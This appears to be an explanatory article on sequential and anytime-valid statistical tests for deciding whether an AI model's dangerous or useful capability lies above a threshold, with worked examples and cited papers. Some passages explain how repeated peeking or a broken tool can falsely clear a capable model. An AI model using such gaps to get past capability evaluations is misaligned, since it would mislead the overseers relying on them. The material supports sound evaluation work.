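# Sequential adaptive testing of whether an AI model is above or below a capability threshold

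## What is being decided, and what counts as an error

Sequential adaptive testing is a way to decide whether an AI model's ability at some kind of task lies above or below a fixed level. The tester runs the model on one task at a time, looks at each result, and stops once the results support an answer with a stated limit on the chance of being wrong. The method is sequential because the results determine how long the test lasts. It is adaptive when they also determine what the tester tries next. Most of the statistical methods come from factory inspection, weapons testing and clinical trials, and their use on language models is recent.

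Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a model can exploit a certain class of software flaw more than 20 percent of the time. It runs the model 20 times, and the model succeeds twice. The observed rate is 10 percent, half the threshold, but that isn't enough to conclude that the true rate is below 20 percent. A model whose true rate is exactly 20 percent gets two or fewer successes in 20 attempts about 21 percent of the time, and a model at 25 percent does so about 9 percent of the time. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for 2 out of 20 runs from about 1 percent to about 32 percent, which includes rates well below and well above the threshold.

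More attempts would help, but the number needed depends on the model's true success rate, which the team does not know. Suppose the team settles on 100. If the model cannot do the task at all, its first 14 attempts fail. A model with a 20 percent success rate would fail 14 times in a row only 4.4 percent of the time, so the other 86 attempts add little information. But if the true rate is 18 percent, 100 attempts produce 20 or more successes about one time in three. With a 5 percent chance of error either way, a fixed sample needs roughly 130 attempts to distinguish 20 percent from 10 percent, about 620 to distinguish it from 15 percent, and more than 4,000 to distinguish it from 18 percent.

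In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed-size benchmarks in general keep running after the outcome is clear and can still collect too little data to separate close contenders. On records of 206 vision-language models, they cut evaluation costs by 80 percent by stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points either way. That figure is for measuring a score, and a threshold decision can need far fewer trials or far more. For threshold decisions, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, report that the sequential probability ratio test, the original method of this kind, saves up to 40 percent of trials on average when the capability really is absent. They also find that several widely cited reports of an absent capability used too few trials for the thresholds that their policy claims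 imply. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shrink language-model benchmarks, notes that the savings depend on how difficult the case is, and that early stopping is reliable only under a valid stopping rule, so testers cannot simply stop whenever the results look good.

### The terms

A *trial* is one run of the model on one task, scored as success or failure, or sometimes with a number between 0 and 1. The *success rate*, written p here, is the probability that a trial succeeds under stated conditions (the tasks, tools, prompts and budget). These conditions matter as much as the model does. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) notes that changing the scoring rule or the way testers draw out harmful output changes its measured rate, even though the model stays the same.

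The *threshold*, written γ, is the success rate that separates "above" from "below". *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives an example from cyber security, in which the threshold is a 10 percent success rate at writing code to spread through a network and cause damage. It also urges evaluators to agree on the threshold while they design the test, because disagreements are much harder to settle once the results are in. The *gap* is the distance between p and γ.

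The test can wrongly declare a model to be below the threshold (*false clearance*) or above it (*false alarm*).

The 20 attempts in the opening example only weakly distinguish a true success rate of 10 percent from one of 20 percent. Each success is half as likely at 10 percent as at 20 percent (0.1/0.2), so it multiplies the evidence for 10 percent over 20 percent by 0.5. Each failure multiplies it by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Two successes and 18 failures give 0.5² × 1.125¹⁸, or about 2.1, so the result favours 10 percent by only about two to one.

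The average of the logarithm of these factors, per trial, is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler). For success-or-failure data it is

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is the true rate and q the rate under test. For the example, d(0.10, 0.20) = 0.1 ln 0.5 + 0.9 ln 1.125 ≈ 0.037. Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to a logarithm of about 3.0, so a model at 10 percent needs on average around 80 trials to build it up. At a true rate of 15 percent the divergence is only 0.0084, and the same evidence takes about 360 trials. Halving the gap has cost more than four times as many trials. Close to the threshold, d is roughly the gap squared divided by 2γ(1 − γ), and so the price climbs steeply. (The order of the arguments matters: d(0.20, 0.10) is 0.044.)

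A procedure is *δ-correct* (δ-PAC in some older papers) if it gives a wrong answer with probability at most δ for every true success rate p except p = γ, where neither "above" nor "below" is right. This guarantee assumes that the trials are independent and share one success rate. The *sample complexity* of a procedure is the expected number of trials it uses before stopping, and a tester wants the δ-correct procedure with the smallest sample complexity.

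Since d(p, γ) shrinks to zero as p approaches γ, a δ-correct test with γ at 20 percent could run almost indefinitely on a model at 19.9 percent, to settle a difference too small to matter. To avoid this, the tester can set a *tolerance*, a band of width ε around the threshold within which either answer is acceptable. With a band 4 points wide, for example, either answer will do for a model between 18 and 22 percent. The tester has to choose the width before the test, based on what differences matter in practice.

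A *fixed-confidence* design sets the error limit δ and lets the number of trials vary, while a *fixed-budget* design sets the number of trials and makes the error as small as it can. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, give the standard argument for letting the number of trials vary. In their example, a tester knows the means of two normally distributed quantities but not which mean belongs to which. For the same small error limit, the best sequential test uses on average about a quarter of the observations that the best fixed-size test needs. They also show that this advantage vanishes when the means are unknown, and that for success-or-failure data the fixed-size test needs fewer observations.

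That result is less damaging to sequential testing than it sounds, because it compares a sequential test with a fixed budget of the right size, and a tester can't choose that size without already knowing roughly how large the gap is. Fixed confidence also has a theoretical advantage. Degenne (2023) explains in *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* that a single fixed-confidence procedure can approach the minimum expected number of samples for every set of true rates as δ becomes small. Under a fixed budget, no single procedure does as well for every set of rates, even when the task is simply to find the higher of two success rates.

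### Where the methods come from

Inspectors had the basic idea of sequential testing before the Second World War. In 1929 Dodge and Romig proposed taking a small sample from each batch of manufactured goods and a larger one only in borderline cases (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020, *A Review of Sequential Analysis*). The theory dates from 1943, when a US Navy ordnance officer wanted a rule, set in advance, for ending gunnery trials early. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman, at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, suspected that a test designed to stop early could outperform the best fixed-size test, and they took the problem to the mathematician Abraham Wald. By Wallis's account, Wald first guessed that such tests would be less powerful than existing ones, but a day later he phoned to say that they were more powerful and that he could construct them (Conversable Economist,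 2020, *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis*). Wartime secrecy delayed publication, and the full theory appeared in Wald (1945), *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

Wald's tester decides only when to stop. Herman Chernoff added the choice of which experiment to run next. Bandit theory, which goes back to Thompson's 1933 work on medical trials, studies the same choice, usually described as a gambler choosing among slot machines. Much of that literature is about maximizing the total reward along the way, but a branch with roots in the 1950s is concerned only with reaching a correct answer at the end. Mastery tests in education have the same structure. *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier, 2018) gives the example of certifying that a student understands a range of subjects well enough, using as few questions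 as possible.

### Four questions

In bandit theory, an *arm* is anything that a tester can sample repeatedly, originally a slot machine. In a capability test, an arm may be a task, a prompting method or a model. With more than one arm, "is it above the threshold?" can mean several different questions. Suppose a team tries three prompting methods on one model, with true success rates of 5, 26 and 28 percent, and the threshold is 20 percent.

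| Question | Possible answers with K arms | Correct answer here |
|---|---|---|
| Is this one rate above the threshold? | 2 | For the first method, no |
| Is any of the rates above it? | 2 | Yes |
| Which of the rates are above it? | 2^K | The second and third |
| Which rate is highest? | K | The third |

The questions take different amounts of testing because they require different evidence. The team can answer the second question once either of the two strong methods has shown a rate clearly above 20 percent, without learning anything more about the others. To answer the third, the team must keep testing until it has placed every method above or below the threshold, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe this question as strictly harder for that reason. (They study whether the lowest of several rates falls below a threshold, but the same mathematics applies.) The answer to the fourth question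 does not depend on the threshold. Here the team must distinguish 28 percent from 26 percent, even though both rates are well above the threshold. If the rates were 5, 12 and 18 percent, there would still be a best method, although none would reach the threshold.

For a dangerous capability, the relevant question is often whether any method works, because someone who wants to misuse the model needs only one. A tester who tries to find the best method will spend trials on a ranking that doesn't affect the decision.

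A benchmark score pools many tasks into one success rate, which can be treated as a single arm by running the model on a randomly chosen task each time and recording the result. Suppose the model always completes one of ten tasks and never completes the other nine. Its pooled rate is 10 percent, below a threshold of 20 percent, but its rate on one task is 100 percent. The model is therefore below the threshold if the test is about the pooled rate and above it if the test is about whether any task's rate exceeds the threshold. Neither answer is a statistical error, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand whether the danger lies in general competence or in a single thing the model can do.

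### Which error is worse

When the capability is dangerous, false clearance is usually the worse mistake, because a developer may release the model without necessary safeguards and some of the resulting harm may be irreversible. A false alarm leads to extra safeguards or a delay. These are real drawbacks, but further testing can normally reverse them.

When the test certifies usefulness, the worse error is instead to declare a model "above" when it is below. For example, a hospital may want a model that drafts discharge letters correctly more than 95 percent of the time, and its main concern is accepting one that doesn't. This is still a false alarm under the definitions here, because the names indicate only the direction of the mistake. How serious the mistake is depends on what the success rate measures.

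In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) design a test that treats the two possible errors differently. They measure how often the model gives unsafe or incorrect answers, and start by assuming that this rate is at or above the tolerated level. They certify the model only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. This procedure caps the chance of certifying an unreliable model, and they then work out how often it fails to certify a safe and useful one.

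A tester can set different limits for the two kinds of error. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) lets the investigator choose both risks, each tied to its own value of the quantity under test. A safety team might allow a 1 percent chance of false clearance and a 10 percent chance of false alarm. The stricter limit adds fewer trials than one might expect. For a model at 10 percent and a threshold of 20 percent, reaching evidence of 100 to 1 takes about 125 trials on average, compared with roughly 80 for evidence of 20 to 1. Halving the gap between the model and the threshold, as above, adds far more trials than cutting the permitted error to a fifth.

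Kaur bases the evidence required on how much worse a missed danger is than a needless delay. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad, a tester should clear a model only when the odds that it lies above the threshold are below 1 to 20. Those odds depend on the trials and on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand, which an error limit does not take into account. If 90 of 100 models are above the threshold and a test errs exactly 5 percent of the time in each direction, it clears on average 4.5 of the dangerous models and 9.5 of the others, so nearly a third of the cleared models are dangerous.

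People will also disagree about how serious each error is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that some parties would rather accept unnecessary audits, while others would rather accept missed ones, when rules are set for when a company must be audited. A similar disagreement is likely over capability tests, because the developer bears the losses from a delay and the public bears much of the harm from wrongly clearing a model.

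A real test also has a limit on the number of trials, and it may reach that limit before the evidence is sufficient. Wojton and colleagues cite a US military reliability handbook that advises planners to budget for the longest test they can allow, rather than for the point at which they expect a decision. For a dangerous capability, the sensible default is then to treat the model as above the threshold, since running out of trials is no evidence of safety. Some developers add protection by lowering the threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes safety buffers, which trigger action before a model reaches the dangerous level. A buffer reduces the harm from a false clearance near the threshold, but it also causes more alarms about models that have not yet reached that level.

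## Testing one success rate against a threshold

Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses two reference rates, one on each side of the threshold, and compares how well each fits the results. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 10 percent. The safety team wants to clear a model if its rate is 5 percent and flag it (declare it above the threshold) if its rate is 20 percent, and allows a 5 percent chance of error in each case. These error limits do not cover models with rates between 5 and 20 percent. *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, a US Census Bureau report, states the problem in the same form, with one small rate, one large rate and a permitted error for each.

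### Wald's test step by step

After each trial, the tester updates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the success rate is 20 percent, divided by their probability if it is 5 percent. As in the earlier example of 20 attempts, a success multiplies the ratio by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and a failure multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Adding is easier than multiplying, so the tester keeps the natural logarithm of the ratio. It starts at zero, and each success adds 1.39 while each failure subtracts 0.17.

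Two boundaries decide when to stop. Let α be the permitted chance of a false alarm at the lower reference rate, and β the permitted chance of a false clearance at the upper one. Wald's usual boundaries are

flag the model when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α),

clear the model when the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)).

With both limits at 0.05 the boundaries are ln 19 and −ln 19, or about ±2.94. In practice the tester can forget the logarithms and count successes:

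| Successes so far | Flag if the latest success came by trial | Clear at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 18 |
| 1 | – | 27 |
| 2 | – | 36 |
| 3 | 10 | 45 |
| 4 | 19 | 54 |
| 5 | 28 | 63 |

Eighteen straight failures bring the total to −3.09 and clear the model, while 17 bring it to −2.92, which is not quite enough. Three successes in 10 trials bring the total to 2.96 and flag the model. If the third success comes on trial 11 instead, the total reaches only 2.78 and the test continues. Each success delays clearance by nine trials, counting the success itself and the roughly eight failures needed to cancel it.

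With the unequal limits from earlier, 1 percent for false clearance and 10 percent for false alarm, the boundaries become −4.50 and 2.29. Clearing the model then takes 27 straight failures, and two successes in the first four trials are enough to flag it.

The number 19 limits both of the test's error rates. Every sequence of results that ends in a flag is at least 19 times as likely at a success rate of 20 percent as at 5 percent, because the upper boundary is where that ratio reaches 19. If a is the probability of flagging a model at 5 percent and c is the probability of clearing one at 20 percent, then the probability of flagging a model at 20 percent, 1 − c, is at least 19a. The same reasoning at the lower boundary shows that 1 − a is at least 19c. Neither error rate can therefore exceed 1/19, or 5.3 percent, and adding the two inequalities shows that a + c cannot exceed 10 percent.

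With the approximate boundaries, one of the error rates could still be slightly above the 5 percent the team asked for. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) note in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that popular software packages use them anyway. Boundaries at ratios of 20 and 1/20 (logarithms of ±3.00) keep both error rates within the limit. In this example, they leave the clearance column of the table unchanged, and flagging the model only requires the third success to come by trial 9 instead of trial 10.

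Much of modern sequential testing relies on the same argument that justifies the safer boundaries. If the true rate is 5 percent, a trial multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4 with probability 0.05 and by 0.84 with probability 0.95, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. The ratio therefore behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars. At a true rate of 3 percent, the average multiplier falls to 0.94, so false alarms become rarer. *Likelihood-Ratio E-Value Monitoring for Benchmark-Based Decisions in Early-Phase Oncology Trials* (2026) uses this argument for cancer drugs, where one limit covers every response rate at or below the lower reference rate and the other covers every rate at or above the upper one.

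### How long the test lasts

The expected number of trials is the expected final total divided by the average change per trial, a result also due to Wald. For a model with a 5 percent success rate, the average change is −0.094, the negative of the KL divergence d(0.05, 0.20). If the test always ended exactly on a boundary, the total would be −2.94 in 95 percent of runs and +2.94 in the other 5 percent, for an average of −2.65. Dividing by −0.094 gives about 28 trials. For a model with a 20 percent success rate, the average total would be +2.65 and the average change is +0.140, which gives about 19 trials.

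The total rarely stops exactly on the boundary. Each success adds 1.39, so when the total reaches the upper boundary it usually goes past it. Statisticians call this overshoot. With success-or-failure data, we can add up the probabilities of all the paths the test can take, which gives exact answers of about 31 and 23 trials. The error rates are lower than the team allowed, at 3.2 percent for false alarm and 4.5 percent for false clearance.

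A fixed-size test needs 50 trials to keep both errors under 5 percent, with six or more successes as the rule for flagging (the normal approximation suggests 46, which is slightly too few). Wald's test therefore saves about 39 percent of the trials on average when the model is at 5 percent, and about 55 percent when it is at 20. The picture changes for models between the reference rates:

| True success rate | Chance that the test clears the model | Expected trials |
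|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 100 percent | 18 |
| 5 percent | 97 percent | 31 |
| 10 percent | 64 percent | 44 |
| 15 percent | 20 percent | 35 |
| 20 percent | 4.5 percent | 23 |

The row for 15 percent should worry a safety team, because the test clears such a model one time in five even though it is well above the 10 percent threshold. The 5 percent limit on false clearance applies only from 20 percent upwards, but someone who reads "cleared at a threshold of 10 percent, with 5 percent error" will probably assume it applies to every model above 10 percent. For that to be true, the team must set the upper reference rate at the threshold itself. With reference rates of 5 and 10 percent, the formula above gives about 159 trials for a model at 5 percent, instead of 28. For a dangerous capability, I expect most of the argument to be about where to set the upper reference rate, but a report that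 gives only the threshold and the error rate leaves it out.

### What the optimality result covers

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or smaller error probabilities at the two reference rates needs fewer trials on average at either rate than the sequential probability ratio test. One procedure is rarely best in two situations at once, and this result is a large part of why the test is still in use.

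The test is optimal only among tests whose error rates are no higher than its actual ones. In the example these are 3.2 and 4.5 percent, so a different test that allowed the full 5 percent for each error might finish sooner. Fischer and Ramdas make use of some of this unused error allowance. Evidence beyond the boundary doesn't change the decision, so they discount it in advance and enlarge each multiplier as much as the error guarantee then allows. The resulting test never stops later than the one with the safer boundaries. In their simulations, it also needed fewer observations than the usual approximate version and kept both errors within their limits.

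The result also doesn't cover models whose success rates fall between the reference rates. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test*, the expected number of trials for these models can exceed the size of the fixed test. That does not happen in the example, where the highest average is about 44 trials, compared with 50 for the fixed test. But some individual runs last more than 100 trials, because Wald's test has no maximum length.

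In 1957 Kiefer and Weiss asked which test keeps the worst average as low as possible.

Gary Lorden's 2-SPRT runs two one-sided tests at once, using a third success rate between 5 and 20 percent. If the third rate is 11 percent, the tester clears the model once the results are 20 times as likely at 11 percent as at 20 percent, and flags it once they are 20 times as likely at 11 percent as at 5 percent. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, if the third rate is well chosen, the worst-case average number of trials approaches the lowest possible as the permitted error rates shrink.

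The 2-SPRT is slower on easy cases. A model that never succeeds needs 29 failures to pass, compared with 18 under Wald's test. But the 2-SPRT always ends by trial 104, because by then any possible count of successes is at least 20 times as likely at 11 percent as at one of the other two rates. A team with a fixed budget may find that worth the extra trials. Software is an obstacle. Stepanov and Novikov (2026), in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, found no packaged version of the 2-SPRT and wrote an open one. They also found that most open programs for fully sequential tests require the complete list of results at the start, which makes them awkward to use when each result determines whether to run another trial.

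### The minimum cost of a correct answer

The tester chooses the reference rates. δ-correctness is a stricter requirement, under which the error limit must hold for every rate above or below the threshold, however close. Any procedure that meets it needs at least a certain number of trials on average, and this lower bound can be derived in a few steps.

Take a model whose true rate p is below the threshold γ, and a rival rate q above it. A δ-correct test must answer "below" with probability at least 1 − δ if the rate is p, and with probability at most δ if the rate is q. By Wald's identity, the trials supply evidence against q worth E[N] × d(p, q) on average, where E[N] is the expected number of trials. The final answer depends only on the trials, so it cannot carry more evidence than they do. But an answer that comes out "below" with probability 1 − δ in one case and δ in the other carries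 evidence of at least kl(δ, 1 − δ), the KL divergence between success rates δ and 1 − δ. So E[N] × d(p, q) must be at least kl(δ, 1 − δ). This holds for every q above γ, and the demand is greatest when q is just above it, which gives

E[N] ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ) / d(p, γ).

The same argument works for a model above the threshold. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) applies the inequality behind this argument to the harder problem of finding the best of several arms, where the evidence adds up across the arms.

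For δ = 0.05, kl(δ, 1 − δ) is 2.65, the same number as in the calculation of Wald's expected trials. Apart from overshoot, Wald's test therefore uses the minimum expected number of trials needed to tell its two reference rates apart. The table gives the minimum expected number of trials at δ = 0.05.

| Distance of the true rate below the threshold | Threshold 50 percent | Threshold 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
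| 20 points | 32 | 12 |
| 10 points | 132 | 72 |
| 5 points | 529 | 316 |
| 2 points | 3,312 | 2,065 |
| 1 point | 13,249 | 8,373 |

At a threshold of 50 percent, the minimums are the same for models equally far above and below it, so a model at 60 percent needs at least 132 trials on average and a model at 52 percent at least about 3,300. The figures in the column for 20 percent are roughly half the fixed sample sizes given earlier for the same distances. Those sizes assumed that the tester already knew the distance, which a δ-correct test does not assume. Methods that monitor a test continuously without reference rates come close to these minimums when δ is small.

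If a model's success rate equals the threshold γ, a δ-correct test stops with probability at most 2δ. With δ = 0.05, at least 90 percent of tests on such a model never end. To see why, fix any number of trials n. For every rate above γ, the chance that the test stops within n trials and answers "below" is at most δ. This chance changes continuously with the rate, so it is also at most δ at γ itself. The same argument for rates below γ shows that the chance of stopping within n trials and answering "above" is at most δ at γ. The test therefore stops within n trials with probability at most 2δ, and since this holds for every n, the chance that it ever stops is also at most 2δ.

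A tolerance removes the problem by changing what the tester has to rule out. Take a threshold of 50 percent and a tolerance band from 48 to 52 percent. Wald's test, with the edges of the band as reference rates, stops when successes outnumber failures by 37 or failures outnumber successes by 37. A model at exactly 50 percent, which could have kept the earlier test going forever, now takes 1,369 trials on average, the highest average for any success rate. A model at 52 percent takes about 834, compared with at least 3,312 without the band, when the tester would have to rule out rates just below 50 percent. The band means the tester only has to rule out 48 percent, which is twice as far from 52 percent and so takes about a quarter as many trials.

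### Runs without a success

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often see no successes. If the true success rate is q, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. For this chance to be at most 5 percent, n must be at least 29 when q is 10 percent, 299 when q is 1 percent, and 2,995 when q is 0.1 percent. At the same 5 percent level, n failures and no successes rule out rates above about 3/n.

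A test that stops at the first success or after n trials is Wald's test with the lower reference rate set to zero. A model with a rate of zero never succeeds, so a single success ends the test and flags the model. The test is therefore short when the model is capable. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Average sample number* entry, it uses (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p trials on average, where p is the model's success rate. With n = 299, that is 20 trials for a model at 5 percent, 95 for a model at 1 percent, and the full 299 for a model that cannot do the task.

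The rule also fails many models that are well below the threshold. A quarter of models with a true success rate of 1 percent fail the 29-trial version, which is meant to rule out a rate of 10 percent. After a single success near the end of a run, a tester will be tempted to give the model another chance. A fixed test of 46 trials that allows one success also keeps the chance of clearing a model with a 10 percent rate below 5 percent. But if the tester starts with the 29-trial rule and switches to the 46-trial rule only after seeing one success, that model has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises to 7.2 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the design has to account for the second chance from the start, as Wald's test does.

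In an ICML 2026 workshop paper, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi frame a negative finding of this kind as a test of whether the true success rate is below a safety threshold. They derive exact tests for a fixed number of trials and add corrections for evaluators who test many capabilities at once. The simplest correction divides the error limit by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and an overall limit of 5 percent, ruling out a success rate of 10 percent takes 51 straight failures per capability instead of 29.

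Their abstract, the only part of the paper on the conference site, does not give the reference rates behind the reported saving of up to 40 percent. The figure is plausible, since the worked example above saves 39 percent for a model at 5 percent. But the saving depends on the fixed test used for comparison. If the model never succeeds, Wald's test clears it after 18 trials, whereas a rule that allows no successes needs only 14 trials to rule out a rate of 20 percent. Wald's test needs the four extra trials because it can also clear models that succeed occasionally. The abstract also does not name the published evaluations it describes as underpowered, so readers cannot check that finding from it. The underlying problem is easy to reproduce, though, since a model with a 1 percent success rate has no successes in 50 trials about 60 percent of the time.

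### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur asks how much a red-team test that finds no harmful outputs should change anyone's mind. Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful behaviour on purpose, and a "success" here is a harmful output. The main example uses 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, and compares harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005. If no prompt produces a harmful output, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should now give the higher one a probability of about 44 percent. This is 0.375 bits of evidence, where one bit doubles or halves the odds.

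The ratio depends partly on the comparison, since a halving of a rare harm is hard to detect. Even comparing 0.001 with a rate of zero, the most favourable case for the clean result, only lowers the ratio to 0.59. A model that produces harm once in a thousand prompts will pass this test more often than not. With Kaur's two rates as reference rates and 5 percent error rates, Wald's test would need 5,885 clean trials in a row to clear a model, and would take about 17,000 trials on average if the model's true rate were 0.0005.

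A clean result is stronger evidence when the harm rates being compared are higher. At 1 percent against 0.5 percent, a clean result on the same 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. Even a result with one harmful output would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 7, because a model at 1 percent would produce about five on average. Kaur examines eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Most are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent, but none is large enough to rule out 0.1 percent. For a harm rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 independent trials without a harmful output could not halve the odds of that rate relative to half that rate. As Kaur acknowledges, these calculations use assumed harm rates. They show what a test of a given size could establish, but don't measure how safe any model is.

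A team can also get more evidence from each trial by using a skilled tester who adapts each attempt to the last. Such a tester might provoke harm in 90 percent of campaigns against a dangerous model and 10 percent of campaigns against an acceptable one. One failed campaign would then shift the odds toward the model being acceptable by a factor of 9, as much as about 4,400 benchmark prompts at the rates of the main example. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the ones before. The 90 percent figure is illustrative, and a team would have to measure its own by running the campaign on a model already known to have the capability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

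## Guarantees that hold whenever the tester stops

Wald's boundaries allow for the tester looking at the results after every trial, but an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval does not. It contains the true success rate in about 95 percent of tests only if the tester fixes the number of trials beforehand and computes the interval once. A tester who recomputes it after every trial, and stops as soon as it lies entirely on one side of the threshold, has a new chance of being wrong each time.

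Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, measured how often repeated looks at the data lead to a false finding by simulating trials of a reading app that has no effect. An analyst compares two groups after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and stops as soon as the ordinary 95 percent interval for the difference excludes zero. Over 20,000 simulated trials, the analyst wrongly found an effect 19.5 percent of the time by the tenth look and 37.6 percent by the hundredth. A single test at the end was wrong 5.1 percent of the time. With normally distributed results, the error rate depends on the number of evenly spaced looks and not on how many observations come between them, so someone who looks after each of 100 observations also has an error rate of about 37 percent.

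The chance of a wrong conclusion keeps growing the more often the tester checks the results. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of a series of trials will repeatedly stray more than 1.96 standard errors from the true rate, however long the series gets. A developer who wants a model just above the threshold to pass as below it could keep testing until the ordinary 95% confidence interval happens to fall below the threshold.

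### Betting against the threshold

The remedy is to run the test as a series of bets, like those of the gambler in the previous section. The tester starts with one dollar and bets that the model's success rate is above the threshold γ. If X is the result of a trial (1 for success, 0 for failure), the trial multiplies the tester's money by

1 + λ(X − γ),

where λ is the size of the bet. The tester chooses λ before each trial, may use all the earlier results to do so, and keeps it between 0 and 1/γ so that the money never goes below zero.

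If the success rate is p, the average multiplier is 1 + λ(p − γ). When p is at or below γ, this is at most 1 for every permitted λ, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. The expected amount of money never exceeds one dollar, whatever stopping rule the tester uses. Statisticians call a running total with this property an *e-process*.

The gambler's 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 dollars is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It limits the probability that the tester's money ever reaches 1/δ dollars to at most δ. If a tester who stops on reaching 1/δ dollars got there with probability greater than δ, the average amount at stopping would exceed δ × 1/δ, or one dollar, which is impossible. So with δ = 0.05, the tester can check after every trial and flag the model if the money ever reaches 20 dollars.

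Take a threshold of 20 percent and λ = 1.25. A success then doubles the money, and a failure costs a quarter of it. A run of nine trials might go like this:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Dollars | 2 | 1.50 | 3 | 6 | 4.50 | 9 | 18 | 13.50 | 27 |

The tester flags the model at trial 9.

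To clear a model, the tester bets on failure instead, with multiplier 1 + λ(γ − X) and λ at most 1/(1 − γ). With λ = 0.625, each failure multiplies the money by 1.125 and each success halves it. These are the factors from the opening example, where two successes in 20 attempts gave evidence of about 2.1 to 1. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that for bets on success with λ = (q − γ)/(γ(1 − γ)), the money equals Wald's likelihood ratio for a success rate of q against one of γ. The same holds for bets on failure with the sign of λ reversed. A tester can run both bets side by side, each with the full error limit δ, because only one of the two answers can be wrong for any model.

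The tester can also change the bet along the way. After two successes in 20 attempts, the tester has 2.08 dollars and could bet the maximum, λ = 1.25. Each failure then multiplies the money by 1.25, and a single success loses all of it. Eleven straight failures bring the money to about 24 dollars and clear the model. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, describe an equivalent way to finish. A tester with M dollars may run one last fixed-size test with an error limit of M × δ, which here is 10.4 percent. That test would also need eleven straight failures.

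They also point out that a tester can report an inconclusive total and let someone else continue from it later. This solves the earlier problem of giving a model a second chance after a single success. But the next tester must start with the 2.08 dollars. If a team is allowed to abandon an unlucky run and restart with a fresh dollar, the guarantee no longer covers the whole series of attempts.

The argument uses only the average of X, so it works for any score between 0 and 1. A likelihood ratio would require the tester to know how the scores are distributed. With γ = 0.2 and λ = 1.25, half marks on a task multiply the money by 1.375. Partial credit can also shorten the test. At λ = 1.25, a model that succeeds outright 40 percent of the time takes about 29 trials on average to flag, while one that scores exactly 0.4 every time takes 14. Scores that steady would justify a larger bet, and at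 λ = 5 the tester would flag the model in five trials.

### The error rate in practice

Bhardwaj and colleagues study how to certify that systems built from several AI agents are reliable. To check their betting test, they simulated 8,000 series of 500 tasks each, with a true success rate of exactly 80 percent, and counted how often a bet on a rate above 80 percent ever reached 20 dollars. Reaching 20 dollars at any point counted as an error, so the simulation measures the error rate under the worst possible stopping rule within 500 tasks. Across six bet sizes, the highest error rate was 4.7 percent. In Patra and Jha's reading-app simulation, a similar process had an error rate of only 2.2 percent, partly because the analyst checked the results only once every 10 pupils.

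Every certificate in Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulation is a mistake. The average time to a certificate ranged from 14.6 tasks with their largest bet to 404 with their smallest, and they conclude that a badly chosen bet can make detection 28 times slower, but these are not detection times. With the largest bet, λ = 1.2375, a failure loses 99 percent of the money, and nearly all the certificates come from 14 straight successes at the start. That happens 4.4 percent of the time, which is the error rate they measured for this bet. If the system succeeded 90 percent of the time, the same bet would earn a certificate in fewer than 30 percent of tests. A bet half that size, λ = 0.625, would always earn one eventually, after about 80 tasks on average.

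The guarantee holds even if the trials are dependent or their success rate changes, as long as the chance that the next trial succeeds, given everything so far, is never above γ. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an example that breaks this condition, in which a single fair coin toss decides whether all trials succeed or all fail. Each trial on its own has a 50 percent success rate, but after the first success the rest are certain to succeed. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, eight successes bring the money to about 26 dollars, so the test gives a false certificate half the time.

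They add that a shared fault that makes the agents less reliable cannot cause a false certificate, because their test certifies high success rates. A safety team clearing a model of a dangerous capability tests for low success rates instead, so such a fault can cause a false clearance. If the tester bets the maximum, a broken tool that makes 14 attempts in a row fail is enough to clear a capable model at a threshold of 20 percent.

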